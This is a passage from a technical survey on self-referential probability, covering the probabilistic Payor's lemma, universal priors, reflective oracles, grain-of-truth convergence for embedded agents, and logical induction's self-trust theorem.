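A reasoner's knowledge of its own credences can then be stated consistently. The principle "if my credence in A is r, I am certain that it is r" leads to contradiction when added to classical theories like the one Cieśliński, Horsten and Leitgeb study. Campbell-Moore restates it with a truth predicate, as "if it is *true* that my credence in A is r, then I am certain of it". This version is consistent because no statement of G's exact probability is ever settled as true, so the principle doesn't apply to G. However, in some cases the reasoner has no single credence to act on. Campbell-Moore's axioms are also complete only with an infinite rule of inference, which draws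 a conclusion about all numbers from separate premises about each one, so no machine could check every proof.

A theory that keeps ordinary logic and exact probabilities has to give up more. Van Fraassen called the single-time version of his principle, C(A | C(A) = r) = r, uncontroversial, but Cieśliński and his colleagues prove that it cannot be an axiom even of their weaker theory. It already fails for λ when r = 1. A reasoner who supposes that her credence in λ is 1 should conclude that λ is false, so her conditional credence in λ should be 0, but under the principle it should be 1. She can avoid this conflict only by ruling out the supposition, but that makes her certain of λ, which is what she ruled out. One introspective principle does remain as an axiom: if a reasoner is certain that she is certain of A, then she is certain of A.

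### Payor's lemma with probabilities

Löb's theorem blocks self-trust, but it also lets programs that can read each other's code prove that they will all cooperate. When credences replace proofs, both the obstacle and this use disappear. In February 2023 Andrew Critch drew attention to a substitute, Payor's lemma, which states that if a theory T proves □(□x → x) → x, then T proves x. The following month, *Probabilistic Payor Lemma* (Demski 2023) gave a version for credences.

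B(x) means "Pr(x) > c", where c is a fixed threshold such as 0.9. Demski assumes that if T proves a sentence, T also proves that the sentence has probability 1. He also assumes *weak distributivity*: if T proves x → y, then T proves B(x) → B(y). Suppose T proves B(B(x) → x) → x.

1. T proves x → (B(x) → x), which is a tautology.
2. By weak distributivity, T proves B(x) → B(B(x) → x).
3. Combining this with the supposition, T proves B(x) → x.
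4. Whatever T proves has probability 1 according to T, so T proves B(B(x) → x).
5. By the supposition again, T proves x.

The probabilistic version of Löb's argument failed because of small drops in its threshold. Here, T *proves* the conditional in step 1, so the threshold stays the same.

*Self-Referential Probabilistic Logic Admits the Payor's Lemma* (Kumar, 2023) describes how a group could use the lemma. Suppose three neighbours who reason the same way are deciding whether to pay for a shared well. Let E be "all three pay", and let S be "if we are more than 90% confident of E, then E". They commit to paying if their credence in S exceeds 60%, 80% and 90% respectively. Once that credence passes 90%, all three commitments apply, so their shared theory proves B(B(E) → E) → E. By the lemma, it proves E, and they all pay. A commenter extended this to people who only probably keep their commitments.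 If the theory puts each neighbour's chance of paying above 90%, it proves only that E is more than 70% likely.

The lemma works here because the neighbours can make E true. It doesn't justify similar beliefs about the weather, since no theory should prove that it rains whenever people are confident enough that their confidence in rain is reliable. Also, x is not always desirable. For example, three depositors with matching commitments to withdraw their savings would prove that there will be a run on their bank, and would cause it.

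Demski left open whether a full set of probability axioms, including the two the proof needs, is consistent. The weaker theory in *Axioms for typefree subjective probability* appears to show that it is, because all four of his proposed axioms are among the theory's principles or follow from them, and the theory has a model in the ordinary whole numbers. But the model is odd because it gives every sentence probability 0 or 1. A reasoner described by it is therefore certain that G is true or certain that G is false, and is wrong in either case.

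Kumar claimed that the lemma also holds in the 2013 logic, assuming that a sentence has probability 1 exactly when T proves it. Demski objected that λ has probability 1 although T does not prove it, and Kumar later added a note calling the post's framing somewhat confused. The argument needs less than Kumar assumed, because one can replace "T proves" with "P gives probability 1 to" throughout. Step 2 then holds if P gives probability 1 to its own coherence, and step 4 follows from the outer schema. This also weakens the conclusion to P(x) = 1. For agents who act on P, as in the button case, probability 1 does not guarantee that anyone will act.

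Demski's *Comparing Payor & Löb* (2025) looks for a way to turn Payor's lemma into a general method for making decisions. Cooperation based on Löb's theorem is fragile because it can depend on whether the participants use PA or a slightly stronger theory, even if everyone is confident both are sound. Payor's lemma looks better suited to uncertainty, but Critch's strategy applies to a known game in which someone has already defined what counts as cooperating. Demski had not found a procedure for a probabilistic agent to work out for itself which outcomes to aim for in this way.

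## Priors that include their own reasoner, from 1963 to 2025

Every coherent forecaster is certain that she will be calibrated in the long run. Dawid found one case in which that certainty is justified, when her prior gives a positive probability, however small, to the process that produces the weather. Game theorists call this condition a *grain of truth*. The observer who allowed only for two biased coins did not meet it when her coin was fair.

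Suppose a forecaster's prior gives the true process a positive weight w, a condition known as a grain of truth. Her probability for any event is then at least w times the event's true probability, so any event she gives probability 0 also has a true probability of 0. She gives probability 0 to being miscalibrated for ever, so the true probability of that is 0 too.

The argument also covers finite periods, but its guarantee is weaker. By her own credences, there is at most a 1% chance that her first 10,000 forecasts will be off by more than five percentage points on average. If w is 1/10, the true chance is at most 10%. If w is one in a million, the argument gives no useful limit. In the long run, though, her probabilities for everything still to come approach the true ones by Blackwell and Dubins's theorem, even if the process keeps changing.

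She therefore wants a prior that covers every process she might face. If she is part of the world she predicts, some of those processes contain her or others who reason as she does.

### Putnam's diagonal argument

In 1963 Hilary Putnam argued that no computable inductive method can learn every computable sequence. A simplified version of his argument starts with any program that can calculate, to any precision, its credence that the next digit is a 1.

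1. Ask for the program's credence that the first digit is a 1, to within 0.1.
2. If the answer is 0.5 or more, make the digit a 0. Otherwise, make it a 1. Since the answer is off by at most 0.1, the program's credence in the actual digit is at most 0.6.
3. Show the program that digit and repeat the process for the next one.

Like Oakes's defeating sequence, this one goes against the forecaster every time. But because the method is a program, these three steps also make up a program, so the sequence is computable. Anyone with this second program can predict every digit with certainty, while the original method's credence never rises above 0.6.

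The method had no grain of truth either, because the probability it gives the first n digits is at most 0.6ⁿ, which approaches 0. So no computable prior gives positive probability to every computable sequence. As with Oakes's sequence, if the missing sequence is added to the prior, the new prior gives probability 0 to another one.

### A prior over every program

Also in the 1960s, Ray Solomonoff developed a prior that covers every computable sequence but is not itself computable. It starts from a list of all programs that print digits, including programs that toss coins. Each program gets a weight of 2⁻ᴷ, where K is the length in bits of its shortest description, in a code that keeps the total weight from exceeding 1. Simpler programs therefore get more weight, in the spirit of Occam's razor. The *universal prior* assigns each string of digits the weighted sum of its probabilities under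 these programs.

Suppose the program that prints 010101... has a 20-bit description. Its weight is 2⁻²⁰, about one in a million. The program always prints this sequence, so the universal prior gives the first n digits a probability of at least 2⁻²⁰, however large n is.

This implies a limit on bad predictions. Let a reasoner's surprise at a digit be −log₂ of the credence she gave it, which is 0 bits for a credence of 1, 1 bit for 1/2 and 2 bits for 1/4. The probability of a string is the product of the credences in its successive digits, so the surprises add up. For someone using the universal prior, the total is at most 20 bits over the endless sequence. She can give the actual digit a credence of 1/2 or less at most 20 times, and a credence of 0.9 or less at most 131 times. Someone who always says 50% accumulates 1,000 bits in the first 1,000 digits. If the true process involves chance,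 the expected total surprise of someone using the universal prior is at most K bits more than that of someone who knows the true chances.

Putnam's argument shows why no program can calculate these credences. If one could, the three steps would produce a computable sequence in which every digit carries at least 0.73 bits of surprise. Some program would print that sequence. If that program can be described in 500 bits, the total surprise can never exceed 500 bits, but the sequence would pass that limit within 700 digits.

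One can at least approximate the universal prior from below by running more and more programs for longer and longer, and adding a program's weight when it prints the given string. The total rises towards the correct value, but nobody can tell how close it is, because a program that hasn't printed the string yet may still do so.

### When the reasoner is part of the sequence

Acting on the universal prior is harder than approximating it. To choose between two acts, an agent has to know which has the higher expected reward, and the act that looks better under one approximation may look worse under a closer one. AIXI, an idealised agent that Marcus Hutter described in 2000, predicts with a universal prior over environments and always chooses the act with the highest expected reward. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues explain in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) that no program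 on Solomonoff's list behaves as AIXI does. A world that contains a second AIXI is therefore outside the first one's prior, and the convergence theorem no longer applies.

Putting the agent's own acts into the sequence it predicts does not solve the problem. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) consider a world that copies each act, so that every second digit repeats the one before it. A person would soon notice the rule, but if the acts follow a certain uncomputable pattern, the universal prior's credence in the next copy does not converge to 1. Rescaling the credences at each step so that they add up to 1 fixes this in any world that responds to acts by a fixed computable rule. Wyeth and Hutter do not know whether the agent's own choices would ever follow such a pattern, so they have shown that the usual guarantee is missing,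 but not that the agent would fail.

Game theorists had met the same difficulty. In 1993 Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer studied Bayesian players in an endlessly repeated game. If each player's prior has a grain of truth about the others' strategies, their play ends up close to a *Nash equilibrium*, in which nobody could do better by changing only their own strategy. Priors that meet this condition are hard to find.

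*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) illustrates this with a repeated prisoner's dilemma, where defecting always pays a player more in the current round but both do better if both cooperate. Suppose each player expects the other to cooperate until some round t, or until someone defects, and to defect from then on. Whatever credences the players have about t, their best response is another strategy of this kind, so both have a grain of truth. But if they also consider "tit for tat" possible, which copies the opponent's last move, the best response is no longer among the strategies they consider. Adding it would change their beliefs and so their best responses, which might again be missing.

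### A device that can answer questions about itself

In *Reflective Oracles* (2015), Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano described a way out of this regress. A reflective oracle is an imaginary device that takes a program and a number p and answers the question, "Does this program output 1 with probability greater than p?" The program may toss coins, and it may also consult the oracle. For a program that is certain to output 0 or 1, the rules are:

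- If the probability is greater than p, the oracle answers yes.
- If the probability is less than p, the oracle answers no.
- If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random, with any odds.

The third rule prevents paradox. Suppose a program queries the oracle about whether the program will output 1 with probability greater than 1/2, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. If the oracle were certain to give either answer, the program's output would make that answer wrong. But if the oracle answers yes half the time, the program outputs 1 with probability exactly 1/2, and the third rule then permits any answer. With a threshold of 0.3 instead, the oracle has to answer yes 70% of the time, so that the program outputs 1 with probability 0.3.

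The oracle avoids this contradiction by randomising its answers, whereas the 2013 function P avoided a similar one by having an infinitesimal uncertainty about its own values.

Some programs run forever without output. The oracle may assign their missing probability to either output, as long as it does so consistently.

The existence proof uses Kakutani's fixed-point theorem again, in a version for infinitely many dimensions. In outline:

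1. Describe a candidate oracle by two lists. One gives the probability of a yes to each question, and the other gives each program a value for its probability of outputting 1.
2. For each pair of lists, consider the pairs that could correct it. A program's new value must match its behaviour when it consults the old oracle. The new answer to a question must be yes if the old value is above the threshold and no if it is below, with any odds allowed if the two are equal.
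3. As in the proof for P, these corrections meet the theorem's conditions, so some pair of lists is among its own corrections. Its answers agree with the behaviour of the programs that use them, so it describes a reflective oracle.

No program can calculate the oracle's odds. If one could, a second program could calculate whether the oracle is more likely to answer yes or no about the second program's own behavior, and then do the opposite without any randomness. A program that consults the oracle receives only a single answer, not the odds behind it.

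Leike and colleagues proved, however, that some reflective oracle is *limit-computable*, meaning that a program can produce guesses that approach each of the oracle's odds, although nobody can tell how close the current guess is. The program keeps a table of provisional answers, which it extends to more questions and greater precision. It tests the table by running the programs the questions are about for longer and longer, and revises it when it finds an inconsistency. A reflective oracle therefore cannot be used to decide whether an arbitrary program will eventually stop.

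### A prior that contains its owner

Leike and colleagues then replaced Solomonoff's list with a list of all programs that can query one fixed reflective oracle. The oracle fills in the probabilities of programs that might never produce an output. A reasoner gives every program on the list a positive weight and predicts with the weighted mixture. A program can compute this mixture by querying the oracle, so the list includes a program that makes the same predictions as the reasoner.

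The reasoner also uses the oracle to choose between acts. Suppose two acts have expected values V₁ and V₂ on a scale from 0 to 1. The reasoner writes a program that outputs 1 with probability (V₁ − V₂ + 1)/2 and asks the oracle whether this probability is greater than 1/2. If the values are 0.7 and 0.4, the probability is 0.65, so the oracle answers yes and the reasoner chooses the first act. If the values are equal, the oracle may answer at random, but then both acts are equally good. A reasoner that only estimated the two values more and more precisely could never settle a tie.

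So the list contains Bayesian reasoners whose priors cover the whole list, and it also contains worlds where several of these reasoners interact. Each reasoner has a grain of truth about the others.

This answers Putnam's argument by including his opponent on the list of programs. Let a program query the oracle about whether the mixture's credence in a 1 is above 1/2, and print the opposite digit. The mixture has a grain of truth about this program, so its predictions must approach the program's true probabilities. If the credence were above 1/2, the program would be certain to print a 0, and if it were below 1/2, a 1. Either way, the prediction would be off by more than 1/2. So the credence must eventually stay at exactly 1/2, and the program's digits become very nearly fair coin tosses. A sequence that defeats the mixture at every digit still exists, but no program on the list prints it.

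### Players who learn about one another

Leike and colleagues' main convergence result is about players who do not know the game or, at first, that other players exist. Suppose each player's strategy is *asymptotically optimal*, meaning that in every environment on the list, its expected shortfall from the best achievable reward shrinks to 0. Then, for any margin ε, the probability that a given player is within ε of a best response tends to 1.

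One strategy that meets this condition is *Thompson sampling*. The player picks one environment at random according to her current credences, acts for a while as if it were the real one, and then picks again. The theorem also assumes that:

- there are finitely many acts and observations;
- rewards lie between 0 and 1, and players discount later ones so that the total stays finite;
- a program with access to the oracle can run the game;
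- all the players' strategies use the same oracle.

The result does not cover situations that never arise in play, about which the players may go on being wrong.

Players who simply maximise expected reward by their own credences can fail to converge, even with a grain of truth. Leike and colleagues give an example using matching pennies, in which the first player wins a round if the coins match and the second wins if they differ.

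| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First player | Heads | Heads | Tails | Heads | Heads | Tails |
| Second player | Heads | Heads | Heads | Heads | Heads | Heads |
| Winner | First | First | Second | First | First | Second |

The second player could win every round by repeating tails, tails, heads. But his prior makes it very probable that he will lose all future rewards if he ever departs from constant heads. He prefers winning a third of the time to that risk, so he keeps showing heads and never finds out that he is wrong. The first player keeps to her own pattern for a similar reason. Both priors give the actual game positive probability, and both players can learn to predict everything they see.

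The problem does not arise if, as Kalai and Lehrer assumed, the players know the rules of a repeated game. The 2016 paper presented convergence in that case as an immediate consequence and referred readers to Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), for its proofs about several players. In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025), Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, two of whom co-wrote the 2016 paper, concede that it did not state or prove the convergence result correctly, and they supply a proof. They also show that the players need not know that the others are Bayesian. In matching pennies, players who care little about the future end up choosing heads and tails with roughly equal probability.

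This seems to conflict with a 2001 theorem by Dean Foster and Peyton Young. They added small random amounts to the payoffs, so that two acts almost never have exactly the same expected value. Rational players then have no reason to randomise, and in matching pennies they cannot both predict each other and respond well. Wyeth and colleagues reply that their list is countable, so it omits almost all of these altered games. For the games on the list, the oracle can influence the players' credences enough to make the two acts exactly equal in value.

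That reply shows how much depends on the shared oracle. Wyeth and colleagues call the assumption critical and find it hard to justify for human players. They suggest, more speculatively, that it might suit members of a common culture or the parts of a single mind.

### Predicting one's own acts

In most of these results, the prior is over environments, and the agent chooses its actions from outside them. Meulemans and colleagues instead use a prior over *universes*, which they define as processes that generate both an agent's actions and its observations. The agent therefore learns from its own actions as well as from what it observes.

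Suppose two identical agents play a single prisoner's dilemma. Each gets $3 if both cooperate and $1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $5 and the other gets nothing. An agent who takes the other's choice as fixed will defect. But if she is 90% confident that the other will make the same choice she does, she expects $2.70 from cooperating and $1.40 from defecting. Meulemans and colleagues chose this way of calculating knowing that causal decision theory, which counts only the effects of an act, recommends defection.

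A grain of truth is harder to guarantee for an agent whose prior covers a universe that includes itself than for a weather forecaster, whose prior does not affect the weather. The agent's behaviour depends on its prior and is part of the true universe, so changing the prior can change the truth that it has to cover.

The first main theorem of Meulemans and colleagues assumes a grain of truth, meaning that the prior gives the true universe positive probability. Under this assumption, the agent's predictions of its observations and its own acts approach the true probabilities, with probability 1 in that universe. If the agent plans the best response to its beliefs, the prior must also give positive probability to every finite history. Otherwise, the agent could not evaluate acts it was certain it would not take.

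They construct two priors that meet the condition. The first uses a reflective oracle and works with any prior weights that can be approached from below, as Solomonoff's can. The limit on surprise still holds, so a universe with a 20-bit description adds at most 20 bits of surprise.

The second uses a new device, the *reflective universal inductor*, which answers queries about the universal mixture, such as whether the mixture gives the next digit a probability greater than p of being a 1. Programs that never produce an answer add nothing to this mixture, whereas a reflective oracle assigns their probability arbitrarily. However, all agents that use the device must share one prior, and a program can query it only a limited number of times before each digit. Agents can therefore only approximate the best plan, though their errors shrink and their planning horizons grow over time.

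With either device, several such agents converge on a state in which each acts almost optimally by its own beliefs, though those beliefs can still be wrong about acts that nobody takes. An agent that always plans the same number of steps ahead, and relies on predictions of its own behaviour after that, can fail to reach even this state. A further theorem shows that for some computable environment and some way of measuring program length, such an agent never settles on the best response by its own beliefs, despite having a grain of truth. This refuted a 2023 conjecture by Elliot Catt and colleagues about a similar agent.

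These constructions are still far from anything that could run. Wyeth and Hutter think highly of the version of AIXI that uses a reflective oracle, partly because a program can approximate it and keep improving the approximation as it runs. Their main reservation is that it still assumes unlimited computation, so it is unclear what it implies about a reasoner that improves itself.

### Waiting for the next agent

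Reflective oracles also allow the procrastination paradox, in which every agent leaves a button for a later one to press. Let bₙ be the probability that the oracle assigns to "agent n or a later agent presses the button". A program that watched every agent to see whether this happens might never finish, so it checks agent n and asks the oracle about the rest. Agent n asks the oracle whether bₙ₊₁ < 1, meaning there is a positive probability that no later agent will press the button, and presses it if the answer is yes.

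1. Suppose bₙ is below 1. Since bₙ cannot be smaller than bₙ₊₁, the latter is below 1 too.
2. The oracle must then answer yes, so agent n is certain to press the button.
3. This makes bₙ equal to 1, which contradicts the supposition.

So bₙ is 1 for every n. Each agent then asks whether a probability of exactly 0 is greater than 0, and the third rule lets the oracle answer no every time. If it does, every agent waits, certain that a later one will act. Each bₙ agrees with the next, as the definition requires, and no finite calculation reveals the mistake.

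The function P of 2013 was worse in one respect, because it forced agents that used it with a 99% threshold to wait, while a reflective oracle only allows waiting. The convergence theorems of 2016 avoid this case by assuming that agents discount later rewards, so a delayed reward is worth less to them.

### A poor prior with a grain of truth

The 2016 construction works for every prior whose weights can be approximated from below, and some of these priors are terrible. For example, a reasoner could put almost all its credence in the reversed rule for coins and spread the remaining 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ over the whole list of programs in Solomonoff's proportions. Its prior would still give positive probability to every process on the list, including worlds that contain the reasoner.

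Now she watches a coin that lands heads two thirds of the time. She expects mostly tails, and each toss gives her, on average, only a third of a bit of evidence against the reversed rule. She needs about 1,000 bits to overcome her prior, so she will keep betting on tails for about 3,000 tosses and lose two thirds of her bets. If she had started with 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ instead, she would have needed about three million tosses.

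She could even describe her prior as universal. A program's length depends on its language, and some language gives the reversed rule a very short description and makes every rival's description 1,000 bits longer. For any two suitable languages, the lengths differ by at most a fixed number of bits, but that number can be arbitrarily large depending on the pair.

She also cannot use her prior to check that the true process is on her list. She is already certain that it is, just as the observer of the fair coin was certain that her coin had one of two biases. If she is right, she will eventually predict well, but the theorem gives her no reason to think she is right.

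## Self-trust learned in the limit: logical induction since 2016

A reasoner with a coherent prior learns nothing by calculating, unlike someone who runs a program to find out whether 8,633 is prime. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) proposed a standard for reasoners who are still working things out, and gave an algorithm that meets it. Any reasoner that meets the standard eventually trusts its own later credences, even though it can form statements about those credences.

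### Prices on mathematical statements

The usual betting argument for coherence is too strict for such a reasoner. Anyone who happens to know that 8,633 is 89 × 97 can sell her a ticket on its being prime, and she will lose money without having been foolish. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore require only that no *efficient* betting strategy can make unlimited money from her at limited risk. Their set-up has three parts:

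- A *deductive process* publishes theorems of a fixed theory, such as Peano arithmetic (PA), adding more each day.
- The reasoner posts a daily price for each mathematical statement, between $0 and $1. The price is her credence, and she must buy or sell at that price any number of tickets that pay $1 if the statement is true.
- A *trader* is a rule for placing orders in response to the prices so far, including today's. An efficient trader can work out its strategy for day n in a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of n. Its orders must also vary continuously with the prices, so that a tiny change in price never causes a sudden jump.

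Some tickets never pay out because the theory neither proves nor disproves the statement. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore value a trader's holdings in every *plausible world*, meaning every assignment of true and false that is consistent, by simple propositional logic, with the theorems published so far. A trader *exploits* the reasoner if these values, over all days and plausible worlds, never fall below some fixed level but have no upper limit. A *logical inductor* is a computable sequence of prices that no efficient trader exploits.

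Suppose the reasoner always prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents, and a trader buys one ticket a day. Once the deductive process publishes the theorem, the trader gains 50 cents every day, and it risked only what it spent before then. A trader can also profit from statements the theory neither proves nor disproves. If PA proves "A or B" but neither A nor B, and the prices are 20 and 30 cents, then ten tickets on each cost $5 and are worth at least $10 in every plausible world.

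Unlike coherence and self-recommendation, this standard excludes the reversed rule. Suppose a slow program outputs 0 on every input. After eight 0s, someone using the reversed rule prices "the next output is 0" at 10 cents, and lowers the price after each further 0. A trader can buy one ticket, wait for the calculation to finish, collect $1 and repeat. Someone who reasons this way about the program forever is not a logical inductor, because the deductive process eventually settles each statement, whatever she expected.

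### An algorithm that no efficient trader can exploit

The algorithm of Garrabrant and colleagues combines all the efficient traders into one fund and then chooses prices at which the fund can gain almost nothing:

1. It lists every efficient trader, and gives each one every possible budget in whole dollars. Whenever an order could lose more than the budget in some plausible world, the algorithm scales the order down.
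2. The fund holds the k-th trader with a budget of b dollars in the proportion 2⁻ᵏ⁻ᵇ, and on day n it uses only the first n traders. Its members' losses can never total more than $2, so if even one trader could make unlimited profits, the fund could too.
3. To find the day's prices, imagine raising the price of whatever the fund would buy and lowering the price of whatever it would sell, within the limits of $0 and $1. Since the fund's orders vary continuously with prices, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that this adjustment leaves some set of prices unchanged. At those prices the fund buys only at $1 and sells only at $0, so it cannot gain in any world.
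4. The algorithm searches for fractions close enough to those prices that the fund gains at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars on day n. The fund's total gain therefore stays below $1, and no efficient trader exploits the prices.

Many good properties follow from the criterion alone. The price of each statement converges to a limit, and the limits are coherent. A logical inductor also learns patterns before the deductive process can confirm them. If a program can quickly generate a series of theorems, the inductor's credence in the n-th theorem on day n tends to 1, however long the proofs are. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who, after checking enough of Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved claims and finding them correct, could trust new ones without waiting for a proof.

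### The self-trust theorem

Let Pₙ(A) be the inductor's credence in A on day n, and let Eₙ be the expected value of a quantity according to its credences that day. Let φ₁, φ₂, … be a series of statements that a program can quickly write down. The theorem compares day n with a later day f(n), such as day 10n or day 2ⁿ. It states that

Eₙ(1(φₙ) · w) ≳ pₙ · Eₙ(w).

Here 1(φₙ) is 1 if φₙ is true and 0 if it is false. The weight w is 0 if the later credence in φₙ is pₙ or less, rises steadily to 1 over a short interval above pₙ, and stays at 1 after that. The sign ≳ means that any amount by which the left side falls short of the right shrinks to 0 as n grows.

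If Eₙ(w) does not shrink to 0, dividing both sides by it shows that the inductor's present credence in φₙ, given that its later credence will exceed pₙ, is at least about pₙ. For example, an inductor might now give a statement a credence of 20%, but its present credence given that it will later give the statement more than 95% should be at least about 95%. This inequality resembles Dorst's Trust principle. Garrabrant and colleagues also prove an approximate version of van Fraassen's rule that today's credence should equal the expected future credence.

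A trader could make money if the inductor kept violating the theorem. Suppose the inductor gives a 20% chance to its later credence in A being above 0.90, but only a 10% chance to this happening *and* A being true. On the supposition that it will later be more than 90% confident of A, its present credence in A is therefore only 50%. The trader makes two trades today:

- He pays 10 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if the later credence is above 0.90 and A is true.
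- He sells, for 18 cents, a ticket that pays 90 cents if the later credence is above 0.90.

He is now 8 cents ahead. If the later credence is 0.90 or less, neither ticket pays and he keeps the 8 cents. If it is, say, 0.95, he sells a ticket on A for 95 cents and pays the 90 cents he owes. The first ticket he bought covers the one he just sold, because both now pay $1 if A is true. He ends up 13 cents ahead.

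Once the deductive process has confirmed the results, the trader can look for another mismatch. If mismatches of this size kept appearing in the series, his profits would be unlimited while his risk stayed small. A logical inductor can therefore produce only finitely many such mismatches.

### A statement about the inductor's later credence

The trader's orders must vary continuously with prices, so he cannot sell a full ticket as soon as the later credence passes 0.90. The amount he sells must grow gradually as the credence rises above 0.90, and the weight w grows in the same way.

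A sharp threshold would make the theorem false. Garrabrant and colleagues consider a statement φ equivalent to "on day f(n), my credence in φ will be below 0.5". If the later credence is 0.5 or more, φ is false, so the inductor's credence in φ conditional on that should be about 0, and the inductor learns to make it so. A theorem with a sharp threshold would require this conditional credence to be at least about 0.5.

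The inductor's later credence in φ will be extremely close to 0.5. If it were clearly lower, traders would buy tickets on φ, and if it were clearly higher, they would sell. No efficient trader can predict which side of 0.5 it will fall on. Suppose that, as seen from day n, it is equally likely to be 0.4999 or 0.5001, and that the weight rises from 0 at a credence of 0.49 to 1 at a credence of 0.50:

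| Later credence in φ | Is φ true? | Sharp condition: at least 0.5 | Gradual weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4999 | Yes | 0 | 0.99 |
| 0.5001 | No | 1 | 1 |

The sharp condition picks out only the case in which φ is false. The gradual weight is almost the same in both cases, so the present credence in φ is 0.99 / (0.99 + 1), or about 0.497. This is above the threshold of 0.49, as the theorem requires. If the weight started to rise at exactly 0.5, it would be almost 0 in both cases. Both sides of the inequality would then shrink to 0, so the theorem would hold but put no useful constraint on the credence in φ.

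The inductor can therefore trust its later credences in general while expecting them to be wrong, in a predictable way, about statements like φ.

### No guarantee for any particular day

Because each inference a deductive agent makes preserves truth, the argument for trusting the agent covers every belief it will ever have. The self-trust theorem doesn't rely on a property preserved at each step. It shows only that an infinite series of failures would make some trader rich, so it allows any finite number of failures.

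Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor remains one if its prices are changed on finitely many days. Setting every price to 0 on day 23, or using the reversed rule for the first million days, would still produce a sequence that meets the criterion. Demski and colleagues write that a logical inductor's early credences "can be almost anything", because it has not yet had time to reason. This is a serious problem for an agent meant to plan by its initial credences.

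Nor can anyone calculate in general how long to wait. Suppose a program could give a deadline for any statement and any margin, such that if the statement is a theorem, the inductor's credence in it stays within that margin of 1 after the deadline. One could then decide whether any statement is a theorem by running two searches at once, one for a proof and one for a margin that the credence falls outside after the deadline. If the statement is a theorem, the first search succeeds. If it isn't, the second succeeds, because Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the inductor's credence in a non-theorem settles at a value below 1. But no program can decide which statements are theorems of PA, so no program can calculate the deadlines.

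The theorem also assumes only that the theory is consistent and can describe computations. If an inductor's deductive process publishes theorems of PA together with the false axiom "PA is inconsistent", its credence in the axiom tends to 1, but it still trusts its later credences as much as any other logical inductor does.

Observations raise a similar difficulty. A logical inductor can predict coin tosses that its theory does not constrain. Its limiting credences give every sequence at least a fixed fraction of the probability that the universal prior gives it. But the theorem does not give the size of that fraction, so an inductor may need a great deal of evidence to abandon a bad expectation.

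### What the inductor believes about itself

Garrabrant and colleagues prove the self-trust theorem from outside the inductor. The inductor also forms beliefs about its own credences, and these become accurate in much the same sense as those of the 2013 function P. If its credence in φₙ on day n is between a and b, and not too close to either, the inductor's credence that it lies in that range tends to 1. If its credence in φₙ is clearly outside the range, its credence that it lies inside tends to 0. The margins required around a and b can shrink towards 0 over time. A program can calculate a logical inductor's credences for any given day, whereas no program could calculate P.

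An inductor can also learn how accurate its past forecasts were. If those forecasts concern calculations that will have finished by the time it looks back, then for each n a calculation can settle the statement "my average error on the first n forecasts was below 5%". As n grows, the inductor's credence in the nth statement tends to 1 if all the statements are true and to 0 if all are false. By contrast, Dawid's forecaster is certain of being calibrated in the long run whether or not she will be.

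It is harder to say what the inductor believes about the self-trust theorem as a whole. The proof that the algorithm meets the criterion uses only finite calculations and standard mathematics, so PA can probably carry it out. But the self-trust theorem also assumes that the inductor's theory is consistent, which PA cannot prove about itself. An inductor that uses PA comes to expect no contradiction among proofs of up to 10ⁿ symbols, or up to any other limit that a program can calculate, but its credence in the general statement "PA is consistent" settles strictly between 0 and 1. If PA can carry out the proof, the inductor would be certain, in the limit, that it trusts itself in the theorem's sense *if* PA is consistent.

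This is better than the situation for P, which has to give probability 0 to the claim that it is coherent and satisfies the inner reflection schema. A logical inductor can condition on "PA is consistent", and Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the result is a logical inductor for the larger theory with that statement as an axiom. A logical inductor can therefore use something like the plan that failed for P, which was to gain self-trust by conditioning on a principle it already gave some credence. But the new inductor is equally unsure whether the larger theory is consistent.

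### Eisenstat's changes of mind as conditioning

When a logical inductor's credence in a statement moves from 0.3 to 0.8 overnight, the price has usually changed because the fund's orders did, not because the inductor conditioned on anything. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues conceded in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter account of their work, that this way of updating is "not very transparent". Sam Eisenstat has since found a way to describe such changes as conditioning. He has not published it, but Demski and colleagues present it in an appendix as *Bayesian logical induction*.

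Eisenstat starts with a logical inductor Q whose prices obey propositional logic every day, so a tautology costs $1 and the price of a disjunction of mutually exclusive statements is the sum of their prices. On any day, Q has real prices for only finitely many statements. The others are too "large" for the traders to reach, so they can be given any credences without violating the logical induction criterion. The large statements include complete descriptions of Q's price lists for later days.

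He then defines a second inductor P, unrelated to the 2013 function. It copies Q's prices for the small statements, with slight rounding, and follows three rules for the large ones:

1. Given that a list L will be Q's price list on a certain later day, P's credence in A is the price of A on L.
2. Given the lists for several later days, P uses the latest.
3. P's credence in A today is the average of A's prices on tomorrow's possible lists, weighted by P's credence in each list.

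Suppose A's price is 0.5 today, and P considers two price lists possible for tomorrow, one with A at 0.8 and the other with A at 0.3. By the third rule, P must give the lists credences of 0.4 and 0.6, since 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.5. If the first list turns out to be the actual one, P conditions on it and raises its credence in A to 0.8. The change of mind that looked unexplained is therefore an ordinary Bayesian update, with the new price list as the evidence.

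This makes logical inductors easier to fit into decision theories that require a prior and observations, but it gives no new reason to trust them. The first rule is van Fraassen's principle, built into the definition of P. The rules do not require the later prices to be any good.

Demski and colleagues point out that the rules even allow P to be certain that tomorrow's list will be the same as today's. P would then have given probability 0 to any change in price. This would probably conflict with P's credences in small statements, because logical inductors learn that their prices change. Demski and colleagues conclude that the proposal is incomplete without further rules for credences in large statements.

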